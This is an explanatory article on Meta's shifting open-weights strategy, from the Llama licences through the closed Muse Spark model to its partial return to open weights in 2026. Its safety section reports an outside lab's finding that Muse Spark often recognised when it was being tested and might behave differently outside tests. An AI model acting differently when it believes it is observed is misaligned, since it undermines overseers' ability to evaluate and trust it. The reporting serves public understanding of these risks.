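Zuckerberg seems to have leaned towards openness sooner. The Stack reported that he told financial analysts in April that Meta had an opportunity to help create an open ecosystem, and his argument was commercial. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* reports that he answered safety concerns at an internal meeting and in a podcast interview before Llama 2 came out by saying the models were still limited. He made all these remarks after the leak, so they don't show whether he would have reached the same view without it.

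Meta would have seen some of the demand for LLaMA even without the leak, because people were asking it for access. The New York Times counted more than 100,000 requests, about 25 for every researcher who received the model at the start. But without the leak, Meta would not have seen how much unvetted outsiders could do with the weights.

The leak also discredited the compromise of sharing the weights only with selected researchers. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the attempt to keep LLaMA behind closed doors to Swiss cheese. If weights given to researchers would soon reach everyone, Meta had to either keep the next model on its servers or release it publicly. The leak did not in itself favour openness, since the legal team could treat it as proof of its warnings, and Biderman thought it would make companies less willing to share models with academics.

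Without the leak, LeCun would still have argued for an open Llama 2, and he could have pointed to the queue of applicants. He might well have won, though perhaps later or on narrower terms. Fortune (2024) credits him with pushing for the licence that let businesses use the model.

LeCun told Goldman that Zuckerberg made the final decision to release Llama 2 openly. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, recalled that Zuckerberg had consulted people on every side of the question. Less is on record about the first LLaMA. The New York Times reported that Zuckerberg heard the lawyers' objections and wanted a quick release, but it did not say whose idea it was to limit the model to researchers. In both cases, the opponents these accounts describe were executives and staff who worked under Zuckerberg, so he could overrule them as chief executive without using his shareholder votes.

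## Why did Meta give away Llama 2 and Llama 3?

Meta gave away Llama 2 and Llama 3 because Zuckerberg expected Meta to gain more from other companies building on its models than from selling access to them. Advertising brought in $131.9 billion in 2023, about 98% of Meta's revenue (Meta, 2024), so publishing a model cost the company little income. Zuckerberg gave his reasons most fully in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter he published with Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. Several of those reasons held only under conditions he had described a few months earlier.

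### The Llama 2 licence

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets anyone who accepts its terms use, copy, change and redistribute the model for free, even in a product they charge for. Users own the changes they make but must delete the model if they break the terms and Meta ends their licence.

The ban on training other language models also covers Llama 2's output. A developer could not, for instance, use Llama 2 to generate thousands of sample answers and train a competing model on them, as the Stanford team had done with an OpenAI model to make Alpaca.

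Meta may refuse, for any reason, to let a company with more than 700 million monthly users use Llama 2. The count includes users of affiliated companies' products and covers June 2023, the calendar month before the release. A company that passed 700 million later could therefore keep using Llama 2.

A week after the release, Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta had written this clause for the biggest cloud companies. He said that if Microsoft, Amazon or Google was going to resell Llama 2 as a service, Meta should get part of the revenue (Meta, 2023). But the clause does not mention cloud services or resale. It also excludes a very large company that wants Llama 2 only for its own app. A small cloud company could resell Llama 2 and owe Meta nothing. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals. The clause did help Meta negotiate with the cloud companies, but it fits the aim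 of holding back rivals at least as well.

Other terms protect Meta in court. Meta offers no warranty and accepts no liability, and users must cover Meta's losses if a third party sues over their use of the model. Anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama 2 infringes their intellectual property loses the licence. These terms bind only people who accepted them, so a victim of fraud or hacking could still sue Meta.

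The licence also includes a use policy that forbids crime, fraud, disinformation, malware and help with violence. It bans military use, espionage, work for the nuclear industry and some otherwise legal uses, such as running critical infrastructure.

### How the terms changed

Meta rewrote the licence for each version.

| Version | Companies above 700 million users | Using it to train other language models | People and companies based in the EU |
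|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Need Meta's permission | Forbidden | Same terms as others |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | Need Meta's permission | Forbidden | Same terms as others |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Need Meta's permission | Allowed, if the new model's name begins with "Llama" | Same terms as others |
| Llama 3.2, September 2024 | Need Meta's permission | Allowed on the same condition | No licence for models that handle images |
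| Llama 4, April 2025 | Need Meta's permission | Allowed on the same condition | No licence, since every model handles images |

With Llama 3, Meta began to require public products to display "Built with Meta Llama 3", according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License* dropped the ban on using Llama to train other models. This mattered because the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, was expensive to run but could write good training examples for smaller models. The naming rule meant that those smaller models would advertise Llama.

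Meta kept the limit of 700 million users in its *Llama 3.2 Community License* and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*. Each time, Meta counted users in the month before the new version came out. A fast-growing company could therefore keep the Llama models it already had and still need permission for the next one.

The European exclusion began with Llama 3.2, the first version with models that could interpret images. Meta had complained that European regulation was unpredictable. Europeans could still use products that other companies built with these models, but could not build on the models themselves.

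Meta had little power to enforce its ban on military use, which kept out American contractors who respected the licence but not Chinese developers. On 1 November 2024, as Goldman notes, Reuters reported that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama. Three days later Meta made an exception to its policy, opening Llama to US defence and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir.

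### Who argued for release, and who decided

Yann LeCun argued that open release would attract outside researchers and developers, whose work would improve the models faster and help Meta catch up. The New York Times reports that Zuckerberg told LeCun "I think you're right" at a dinner before Meta had released the first LLaMA. Demand for that model then strengthened the case that LeCun and Joelle Pineau made for releasing Llama 2 widely. Zuckerberg told analysts in July 2023 that the first model's adoption, even as a research release, had "really spurred us to go do Llama 2".

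According to Goldman, other executives objected, asking how Meta could ever charge for a product once customers were used to getting it free, and what would happen legally if someone used the model for a hacking spree. Zuckerberg ended the deadlock, and LeCun recalls him saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

The strength of the opposition is harder to judge because Goldman interviewed people on the winning side and does not name the executives who objected. The warning from Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, was about the first LLaMA.

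Some people close to Meta thought Zuckerberg's position as founder made the change easier. Nick Clegg told Goldman that a founder in charge gives a company "a very short line of command". Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineering leader, believed that only someone like Zuckerberg could have changed the company's direction so completely. But Clegg worked for Zuckerberg, and Meta had laid Meijer off in November 2022, before the first LLaMA. Both described Zuckerberg's authority and standing inside the company, which a respected chief executive without voting control might also have.

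### Independence from rivals' platforms

Zuckerberg's wish for independence came from Meta's experience with phones. Apple and Google run the app stores through which Meta reaches most of its users, and they can take a share of sales or refuse a feature. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the refusals upset him more than the fees. He argued that if a handful of companies ran the only good AI models, they could also tell Meta what it could build. In the July letter, he again wrote that Meta must not depend on a competitor's closed system.

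Zuckerberg told Patel that avoiding dependence made it worthwhile for Meta "to go build a model ourselves". This is a good reason to build a model, but he needed further arguments for publishing it, because a model kept on Meta's own servers would have protected the company from OpenAI and Google just as well.

Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, offered one explanation to Goldman. In Wendell's view, Zuckerberg feared that one or two companies would control all access to AI, and giving away a good model would prevent that by turning models into a commodity, a product that many suppliers sell at a low price. Cheap models benefit Meta, which earns its money from apps and needs AI models to run them, but hurt companies that depend on selling models.

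The strategy works only if the free model is nearly as good as the ones for sale. Zuckerberg accepted this in the letter, writing that Llama had to be "consistently competitive, efficient, and open generation after generation". Goldman reports that by July 2024 Meta's largest Llama 3 model matched or beat the best closed models on several tests. But Meta would have to pay for a new model each time its rivals improved theirs. Meta also kept some of the power that Zuckerberg resented in Apple and Google, since its largest rivals needed its permission to use Llama.

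### Cheaper and better models through outside work

Zuckerberg's favourite precedent was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published the designs of its servers, network switches and data centres. Other companies adopted the designs, suppliers made the parts in larger numbers, and prices fell. He said this had saved Meta billions of dollars. He told Patel that Meta might spend $100 billion or more on AI over time, so Meta would save billions or tens of billions if outsiders found a way to run models 10% more efficiently.

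He had some evidence for this. In July 2023 he pointed out that developers had already made the first LLaMA much cheaper to run by storing its weights less precisely. He also hoped that developers would standardise on Meta's tools, so that Meta could more easily add new inventions to its products. In February 2024 he told investors that open work helped Meta recruit, because researchers want to build things that other people use.

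The comparison with Open Compute is weak, though. Meta saved money on servers because physical parts became cheaper in volume, but copying a file of weights creates no such saving. Rivals can also use any published method for running models cheaply, so Meta gains no lead from it. And Zuckerberg told Patel that people outside Meta could improve a Llama model only so far before they needed a new generation, which Meta would have to train at its own expense.

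Many developers adopted Llama. By November 2024 its models had been downloaded more than 600 million times, according to Goldman, and in March 2025 Zuckerberg announced that the total had passed one billion. Downloads overstate the number of users, because one developer may download many versions and automated systems may download the same one repeatedly. Companies such as AT&T, Goldman Sachs and Accenture used the models, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, estimated that more than 90% of the open models in use were based on Llama. His estimate suggests that in late 2024 Llama was close to being the standard Zuckerberg wanted it to be.

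The benefit to Meta is less clear. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, called the release "a stroke of genius" and thought Meta would otherwise have taken much longer to catch up. Abhishek Nagaraj, an economist at Berkeley's business school, found it "hard to justify" on purely economic grounds. Both views are hard to test because Meta also spent far more on computing over the same period and would have improved its models anyway.

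### No lost sales

In the letter, Zuckerberg argued that releasing Llama did not reduce Meta's revenue the way it would for a company that sold access to its models. Meta did earn some money from Llama, however. The Daily Star's *Meta’s Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals* reported in March 2025 that Meta received a share of what some hosting companies earned from the models, according to a filing in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case in which authors accused Meta of training Llama on pirated books.

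This barely weakens Zuckerberg's argument. He had described such deals on a call with analysts in July 2023, when he expected little money from them in the near term. On the same call, Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told analysts not to expect a separate line of business revenue from Llama.

Other documents from the case show that Meta expected AI to become an enormous business. In such a business, a free model could cost Meta far more than it did in 2024. In June 2024, a month before the letter, Meta estimated that generative AI would bring in more than $2 billion in 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta forecasts AI will rake in $460B to $1.4 trillion in revenues* (2025). That was less than 2% of its 2023 revenue. But its forecasts through 2035 ran from $460 billion in a "Base Case" to $1.4 trillion in a "GenAI Wins Case", as the scenarios are called in written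 answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). The forecasts covered all of Meta's AI programme, including assistants and advertising, so they do not show that it planned to sell access to Llama.

Zuckerberg also argued that the competition was so close that publishing one model gave away no great advantage. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, agreed while the race was so tight, but expected it to slow down eventually. The argument also gets weaker as Meta succeeds, because it fits a company that is level with its rivals or behind them, and Meta was spending tens of billions of dollars to get ahead.

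### Safety through wide scrutiny

Zuckerberg based his safety argument on ordinary software. When anyone can read a program's code, more people look for its flaws, and a fix can spread to banks, hospitals and governments. He told investors in February 2024 that this typically makes open software safer. He also said in the Patel interview that an untrustworthy government or company with a much stronger AI than everyone else might be a bigger danger than wide access to AI.

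Software maintainers can publish a fix that most users want to install, but criminals can keep using an old model even if its developer releases a safer one. When Patel raised the possibility that people would remove a model's safety training, Zuckerberg agreed that some would try, but said that most would use the model unchanged and that defenders with stronger AI could stop attackers with weaker AI.

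That reply is plausible for computer security, where defenders can search for the same flaws that attackers do. Patel asked whether it also applied to biological weapons, since a vaccine takes far longer to produce than a software fix. Zuckerberg said he did not know, and suggested leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training.

Critics disagreed about how dangerous it was to release models openly. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, recalled that OpenAI had once published its models too, until it decided this was "just not wise". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, held that view, though OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep its models closed. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook with Zuckerberg and has funded AI safety work, told Goldman that he did not oppose open models but thought it wrong "to keep releasing ever more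 powerful versions".

Zuckerberg's position was closer to this than the letter suggests. He told Patel that the real dangers from current models, and probably from the next generation or two, were everyday harms such as fraud and help with violence. He could therefore defend releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3 because their abilities were still limited, whether or not scrutiny made them safer. That defence would no longer hold once models became capable of more serious harm.

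### The conditions he attached

Zuckerberg set conditions on openness from early on. The Decoder reported in 2023, before Llama 2's release, that Meta's open approach would need reconsidering if AI reached superintelligence, an ability far beyond that of people. In January 2024 he announced that Meta would try to build general intelligence, AI with a human range of abilities. VentureBeat (2024) reported that Meta might publish the result, and Zuckerberg said it would do so "responsibly". In an interview the same month he declined to commit to openness, but said he would favour it for as long as it made sense and was safe.

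Zuckerberg was most specific with Patel in April 2024, on the day Meta released the first Llama 3 models. "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do," he said. Meta would keep a model closed, he explained, if its abilities changed qualitatively and Meta felt that publishing it would be irresponsible. When Patel asked what such a change might look like, Zuckerberg said that the test was whether Meta could control a model's harmful behaviour, and that he could not list the possible harms in advance.

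Patel asked Zuckerberg whether he would give away a model that had cost $10 billion to develop, assuming it was completely safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg replied. He added that the decision would be harder if the model became the product, because publishing it would drive down the price of what Meta sold. He did not think Meta was in that position yet.

Both conditions left the judgement to Meta. Patel suggested that Meta list in advance the abilities that would rule out a release, as other laboratories had done. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about the most extreme risks, but said that Meta was concentrating on present harms. Meta did not publish a written safety framework until 2025.

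### Did the later closing break a promise?

Meta's public statements in 2024 encouraged people to expect that it would keep its models open. The July letter's title described open source as "the path forward", and the letter presented openness in each generation as the way for Llama to become the industry standard. In December Manohar Paluri, a vice president working on generative AI, told a conference that it was "ridiculous" to imagine a world that would "enclose AI and have an API for intelligence" (an API is the paid interface to a closed model). Fortune (2024) also quoted him as saying that AI would progress in the coming decades "only" through openness.

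Zuckerberg had told Patel that many investors could not understand Meta's openness and assumed it must be a "temporary time" before the company made its models proprietary. He made light of their suspicion by comparing them to Romans who thought of peace as a short rest between wars.

None of this committed Meta to publishing its next flagship model. Three months before the letter, Zuckerberg had told Patel that he had not promised to do so, and had named safety and business as possible reasons to stop. In July 2025 he warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (Nolan, 2025) compares that warning with the letter and notes the "wiggle room" he had left himself.

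On an investor call that month, an analyst asked Zuckerberg whether his views on open source had changed. He said they had not "particularly changed", because Meta had always published some models and kept others closed. He added that some new models were too large for most people to use, so publishing them might mainly help competitors, and that superintelligence would bring new safety concerns (Meta, 2025). He described Meta's AI work as a whole accurately, but he played down the change for Llama, because Meta had published the weights of every main version since 2023.

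Meta therefore broke no explicit promise when it kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, since Zuckerberg had publicly reserved the option to do so. But he had done that in a long podcast interview, while the letter was addressed to the developers Meta wanted to build on Llama. A developer who had read only the letter had good reason to feel misled.

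## Why did Meta keep its next flagship model closed?

Meta probably kept Muse Spark closed because its leaders had come to think that publishing their best model might mostly help competitors, and because early tests of the model pointed to biological risks. The concern about competitors came first. Members of Meta's new AI division discussed a closed flagship in July 2025, when work on Muse Spark had barely begun. By then Llama 4 had disappointed developers, and Zuckerberg had put new people in charge of Meta's AI work.

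### The reception of Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. The Decoder (2025) reported that the models did well on standard tests but struggled with long texts. A dispute over one ranking hurt Meta's reputation more than the results did.

The ranking came from LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had adjusted to give answers people like, but published the weights of a different version, so developers could not download the model that had earned the score. LMArena said in a statement that Meta should have made this clearer (reproduced in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the adjusted model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's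 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, beat the downloadable version when LMArena tested it, according to AiNews.

Meta had not clearly broken a rule. LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, as heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the entry's name. But nobody could tell from the name that the published model would do worse. Some critics also accused Meta of training its models on the test questions, which an executive in Meta's AI group said was "simply not true" (Fortune, 2026).

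The poor reception weakened the case for giving Llama away. In 2024 Zuckerberg had expected Llama to become the industry standard if it stayed competitive in every generation. By mid-2025 Meta still had no reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering. Fortune (2025) named OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba among the rivals pulling ahead. DeepSeek and Alibaba also published their models' weights, so developers who wanted a strong free model could get one elsewhere.

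Meta never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. It finished training the model but delayed the release several times because of doubts about its performance. By May 2025, Meta's engineers reportedly doubted whether Behemoth improved enough on earlier models to justify a release, according to Mezha.

### New leaders

Meta reorganised its AI work twice in about five weeks, and the second reorganisation went much further. The first, in late May 2025, divided much of its AI staff into a product team and a team for Llama and other basic models. No executives left, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025).

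On 12 June Meta announced that it would invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company best known for labelling training data for AI developers. Fortune (2025) reported that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, would move to Meta with a small group of colleagues. The investment was well above Meta's free cash flow for the quarter, which was $8.5 billion after running costs and investment in equipment (Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025).

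Meta's 49% stake in Scale carried no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), and Scale stayed independent. Meta owned nearly half of a company it could not control, roughly the reverse of Zuckerberg's position at Meta. Meta immediately gained Wang, his colleagues and a larger commercial relationship with Scale.

On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff that Wang would be chief AI officer and lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The division would combine the Llama teams, the AI product teams and the older research laboratory with a new group to build the next generation of models. Nat Friedman, who had run GitHub, would lead product work. Fortune, which published the memo, reported that Zuckerberg had earlier tried and failed to buy two AI start-ups, including Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.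 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta was offering researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million.

The memo named eleven recruits besides Wang and Friedman. Seven had helped build OpenAI's models, and the other four had worked at Google or Anthropic. All three companies kept their best models closed. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was still working on Llama 4.1 and 4.2, but he did not mention open release, and Llama 4 was the last version Meta published.

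Zuckerberg listed among Meta's advantages that "our company structure allows us to move with vastly greater conviction and boldness". He did not explain the phrase, but it most likely refers to his voting control. He was arguing that Meta could afford a large and risky investment in superintelligence, not discussing whether it should publish the result.

The reorganisation also placed Yann LeCun's old laboratory under Wang. LeCun had been the leading advocate of open release inside Meta. Techflie's *Alexandr Wang wants AI's feuding leaders to take a chill pill* (2026) reports that he had left the company by May 2026, and that he had criticised Wang but the two had since met. The talks about a closed model began before LeCun left, so his departure did not prompt them.

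### The first talks about closing

The New York Times reported on 14 July 2025 that a small group of the new division's leaders, including Wang, had met the week before. They discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead, according to two people with knowledge of the matter. Meta had already stopped testing Behemoth when the division was formed, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, which cites the same report.

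A Meta spokesperson said its position was "unchanged" and that it would keep training both open and closed models. In *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, Siegler rejected this because a closed flagship would clearly depart from what Zuckerberg had written a year earlier. Siegler also suspected that some of the leaks came from people inside Meta who wanted to stop the change.

Siegler nevertheless thought Meta might be right to close the model. Outside developers had not pushed Llama ahead of its rivals as Zuckerberg had hoped, and Meta was still paying for the training. Meta had apparently asked other companies to share the cost, but none agreed, since they could use the model for free.

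### "Personal Superintelligence"

Zuckerberg published a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, on 30 July 2025, about three weeks after those talks. His main argument was that everyone should have a highly capable AI that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals. He mentioned open source once, writing that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared "as broadly as possible" but that it would bring new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

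In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wanted to share the models themselves, but in the 2025 letter he wrote of sharing their benefits. He expected people to use superintelligence mainly through personal devices such as glasses, and he pointed to Meta's ability to bring technology to billions of people "across our products". Meta could carry out that plan with a closed model, because people can receive the benefits through an app without holding the weights.

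Keeping the model closed fits badly with another part of the letter, where Zuckerberg contrasted Meta with companies that want to direct superintelligence "centrally" towards automating work. Meta would also run a closed model centrally and decide what its users could do with it. Publishing the weights would have given individuals more of the power he said they should have.

Zuckerberg's promise to be careful was also vague. He didn't name a particular danger, a test a model would have to pass or a person who would decide, so Meta could have kept the promise whether it published everything or nothing.

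When Zuckerberg spoke to investors the same day, a JPMorgan analyst asked him about open source, given Meta's search for greater returns on its spending. Zuckerberg said he expected Meta to keep sharing "leading open source models", but he also raised a concern about helping competitors that he had left out of the letter. Investors therefore heard a commercial argument as well as the safety argument he gave the public. A commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2025) interpreted even the letter as a change of business strategy, since an AI that uses Meta's knowledge of its users would be most valuable to Meta if outsiders could not have it.

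On the call, Zuckerberg also defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". Muse Spark fell far short of that, so the concern in the letter, read literally, was about later models.

### Avocado

The new division built its first model under the name Avocado. In December 2025, eWeek's *From ‘Llama’ to ‘Avocado’* (2025) relayed a CNBC report that Meta might keep the model closed. CNBC's sources, people familiar with the project, said Meta had hoped to finish the model by the end of the year and now expected to release it in early 2026. A spokesperson denied any significant delay. CNBC also described friction between the new leaders, who wanted faster work and newer tools, and Meta's older engineering culture, which relied more on consensus.

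Avocado was delayed at least once more. In early 2026, it did worse than rival models in Meta's own tests of reasoning, coding and writing, according to The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026).

Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that Meta planned to publish versions of its new models eventually, but first wanted to keep some parts proprietary and check that publication would not add new safety risks. Wang had indicated that some of the largest models would stay closed. The July talks had been about one closed model in place of Behemoth, but by April Meta had a general plan to publish some models and keep its strongest ones closed.

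### The launch of Muse Spark

Meta launched Avocado as Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. People could use it for free in the Meta AI app and on its website, though Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* noted that Meta might limit how much they used it. The improved service began in the United States, with other countries and Meta's other apps to follow. The model accepted text, images and speech and replied in text.

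Developers got much less access to Muse Spark than they had to Llama. Meta withheld the model's architecture and code, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Quartz, and at launch offered the paid interface only to selected users as a private preview.

The model was good but not the best. The Next Web's launch report gave these scores, where higher is better:

| Test | Subject | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) |
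|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Overall ability | 52 | 57 | 57 | 53 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 89.5 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| ARC AGI 2 | Abstract reasoning | 42.5 | 76.1 | 76.5 | Not given |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Charts and figures | 86.4 | 82.8 | 80.2 | Not given |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical questions | 42.8 | 40.1 | Not given | 14.8 |

Muse Spark led on charts and medicine but was far behind on abstract reasoning. Its scores for charts and abstract reasoning came from a special mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem at once. For medicine, Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians on the training data. Meta also admitted weaknesses in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

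Meta attached more importance to how little computing it now needed for training. It had trained a series of small models with its new methods, measured how their performance rose with computing, and concluded that it could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training computation. Fortune (2026) described Muse Spark as the first in a series of models, each of which Meta would check before training a larger one.

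The same day, Zuckerberg wrote on Threads, Meta's social network, that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Axios wrote that Meta planned to publish a version of Muse Spark, while Quartz and The Next Web wrote only that it hoped to open future versions. None of them gave a date.

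### Safety

Wang is the main named source for the safety explanation. In a Bloomberg interview reported in June 2026, he said Muse Spark had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", above all in biology (quoted in TelecomLive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*). Bloomberg's *Meta AI chief sees opportunity in models’ giving health advice* (2026) reports that Meta reduced these risks before the launch, but that Wang said the finding had helped inform the decision not to publish the model.

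A model could be safe enough for Meta's own apps but too dangerous to publish. In its launch announcement, Meta judged Muse Spark's risks acceptable "given its deployment context", which was a service on Meta's servers. Some of the protections were outside the model, so publishing the weights would have released the model without them.

The tests left some doubt about how Muse Spark would behave in use. Apollo Research, an outside safety laboratory, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model the laboratory had examined. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test may behave differently outside one. Meta found early signs of this effect in a small number of tests, none of them about dangerous abilities, and judged that it did not need to delay the launch. The doubt would matter more if Meta published the weights, because it could not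 recall them, but Meta did not give this as a reason for keeping the model closed.

Safety can explain only part of the decision, because the talks of July 2025 came before any biological findings. Meta's announcement in April gave no reason for withholding the weights. Wang cited the findings two months after the launch but did not describe them, so outsiders cannot judge how serious they were. Axios's sources had mentioned safety checks before the launch, which makes it unlikely that Meta invented the concern afterwards. Safety probably helped keep this particular model closed, and Meta's return to open weights in August 2026 suggests it did not see the problem as permanent.

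### Rivals building on Llama

The best evidence for the competitive explanation is what Zuckerberg said on the July 2025 call. He spoke tentatively, saying that Meta would "wrestle with" whether it was useful to share very large models. That description fit Behemoth better than Muse Spark, which Meta's executives said they had designed for speed rather than size.

The stronger version of this explanation comes from anonymous sources. CNBC reported in December 2025 that people inside Meta were frustrated because foreign competitors, including Chinese labs, had used Llama to build rival models. Siegler had suggested in July that DeepSeek might have trained its models partly on Llama's answers, a method called distillation.

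Meta used the same method while becoming less open itself. Bloomberg reported that Meta had trained Muse Spark with help from openly available models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Google, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company learned from such models. Meta also rented models from some of its competitors, as its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told Kantrowitz in July 2026.

This is unflattering, but it makes the motive more believable, because Meta knew from its own work how much a developer can learn from a rival's published model. OpenAI and Google would have learned little from Muse Spark, which was mostly behind their models, but developers further back could have learned a lot. Meta had also just spent nine months on methods that made training much cheaper. Publishing Muse Spark's weights would have revealed its architecture, though not the data or the training process.

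### Revenue from models

Meta's spending gave it a reason to look for income. It invested about $28 billion in data centres and equipment in 2023 and $72 billion in 2025, and it planned to invest between $115 billion and $135 billion in 2026. Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that giving a model away would be harder if the model became the product.

Some of Meta's actions fit this explanation. It opened the private preview of its paid interface on launch day, which *Life After Llama* describes as an attempt to win business customers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that Meta was considering paid subscriptions to its assistant. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, Zuckerberg stressed its low cost.

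However, no named executive gave revenue as the reason for closing the model, and some evidence suggests it wasn't. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told analysts in July 2025 that generative AI would not contribute much revenue that year or the next, and that Meta was not then planning to sell its computing capacity to outsiders. Axios's sources said in April 2026 that Meta was concentrating on consumers and wanted its models to spread as widely as possible, while OpenAI and Anthropic turned towards companies and governments. Meta may have wanted to keep the option of selling access later, which the evidence supports better than a plan to sell it.

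### New leadership

The change in Meta's AI leadership best explains the timing of the decision. Meta had defended open weights for two years, but within two weeks of taking over, its new AI leaders were discussing a closed flagship. Only anonymous sources describe those talks, though the dates of the appointments are public. Most of the new researchers also came from companies that normally kept their best models closed.

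Wang's leadership only partly explains why Meta closed its models, and LeCun might not have kept them open. Axios reported that Wang wanted Meta to offer an American model that developers could use openly. Zuckerberg had reserved the option of closing models before the new AI leaders arrived, and he chose them because Llama was falling behind. Because Llama 4 was weak, any head of AI at Meta would have had to ask whether open release was still worthwhile.

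Wang needed Zuckerberg's approval for any change, as the news site TechCrunch pointed out when the talks became public. Other companies made similar choices under the same competitive pressure. Alibaba had published many of its Qwen models, but shortly before Muse Spark appeared, it kept its most powerful new ones closed.

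## How far did Meta return to open weights in 2026?

Meta partly returned to open weights in 2026. Between August and October it published the weights of a small model and of a large one that it had already replaced, but it kept its best models on its own servers. Publishing weights had also become more costly for Meta because it had begun selling access to its models in July.

### Selling access to Muse Spark

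On 9 July 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and opened its paid interface to developers generally. According to Quartz (2026), this was the first time Meta had charged businesses for access to one of its AI models. Meta had earlier taken a share of what hosting companies earned from Llama, but those companies sold the access.

Meta charged $1.25 per million tokens sent and $4.25 per million received. Zuckerberg put this at about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models. The gap was wider for tokens received, for which *Meta Sparks A Price War* lists prices of $25 per million for Claude Opus 4.8, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Claude Fable 5, about six to twelve times Meta's price. Some models use more tokens than others to do the same job, so a low price per token can mislead. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis also compared the cost per task, and found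 only one model of similar ability, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, that cost less to run.

Muse Spark 1.2 followed on 5 August. Developers could pay the same prices as before, or $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens if they let Meta use their data to improve its products (Willison, 2026). A customer who sent a million tokens and received a million would pay $0.30 instead of $5.50, a discount of about 95%.

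Releasing open weights could deprive Meta of both revenue and data. A hosting company that hadn't paid for the training could sell the same model for little more than the cost of running it. A customer who ran the model privately would send Meta neither money nor data. Zuckerberg had foreseen this difficulty in 2024. Meta had told investors to expect little revenue from generative AI in 2026, but it now had a product that a free copy could undercut.

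### Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer, which Meta published on 10 August under the Apache 2.0 licence, posed little threat to that business. Meta made the 30-billion-parameter model by distillation, training it to imitate the larger Muse Spark. Developers got some of Muse Spark's skill, while Meta kept Muse Spark's own weights private.

Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) describes a model for carrying out tasks on consumer hardware, with a separate component that interprets images. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) suggests using it for coding, document analysis and personal assistants that keep data private.

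Developers could already get similar models elsewhere. In *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Raschka thought the fairest comparison was with a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3.6 series. He also noted that Glimmer can take in about 131,000 tokens at once, half as many as Qwen3.6 or Google's Gemma 4. Anyone who wanted Muse Spark itself still had to use Meta's interface.

Glimmer's licence is less restrictive than any Llama licence, since developers may use Glimmer to train competing models without putting a Meta name on them.

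### "The Future is for Everyone"

Zuckerberg explained the return to open models in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words published on the same day as Glimmer. He argued that people want incompatible things, so a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others' and could not be benevolent to everyone. In his view, better engineering would not solve this. He proposed relying instead on a balance of power, as democracies do, with many people and institutions holding powerful AI and restraining one another.

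He gave the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He applied the same reasoning to hacking. A single owner of a superintelligent system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had access, people could find and repair the flaws in their own systems.

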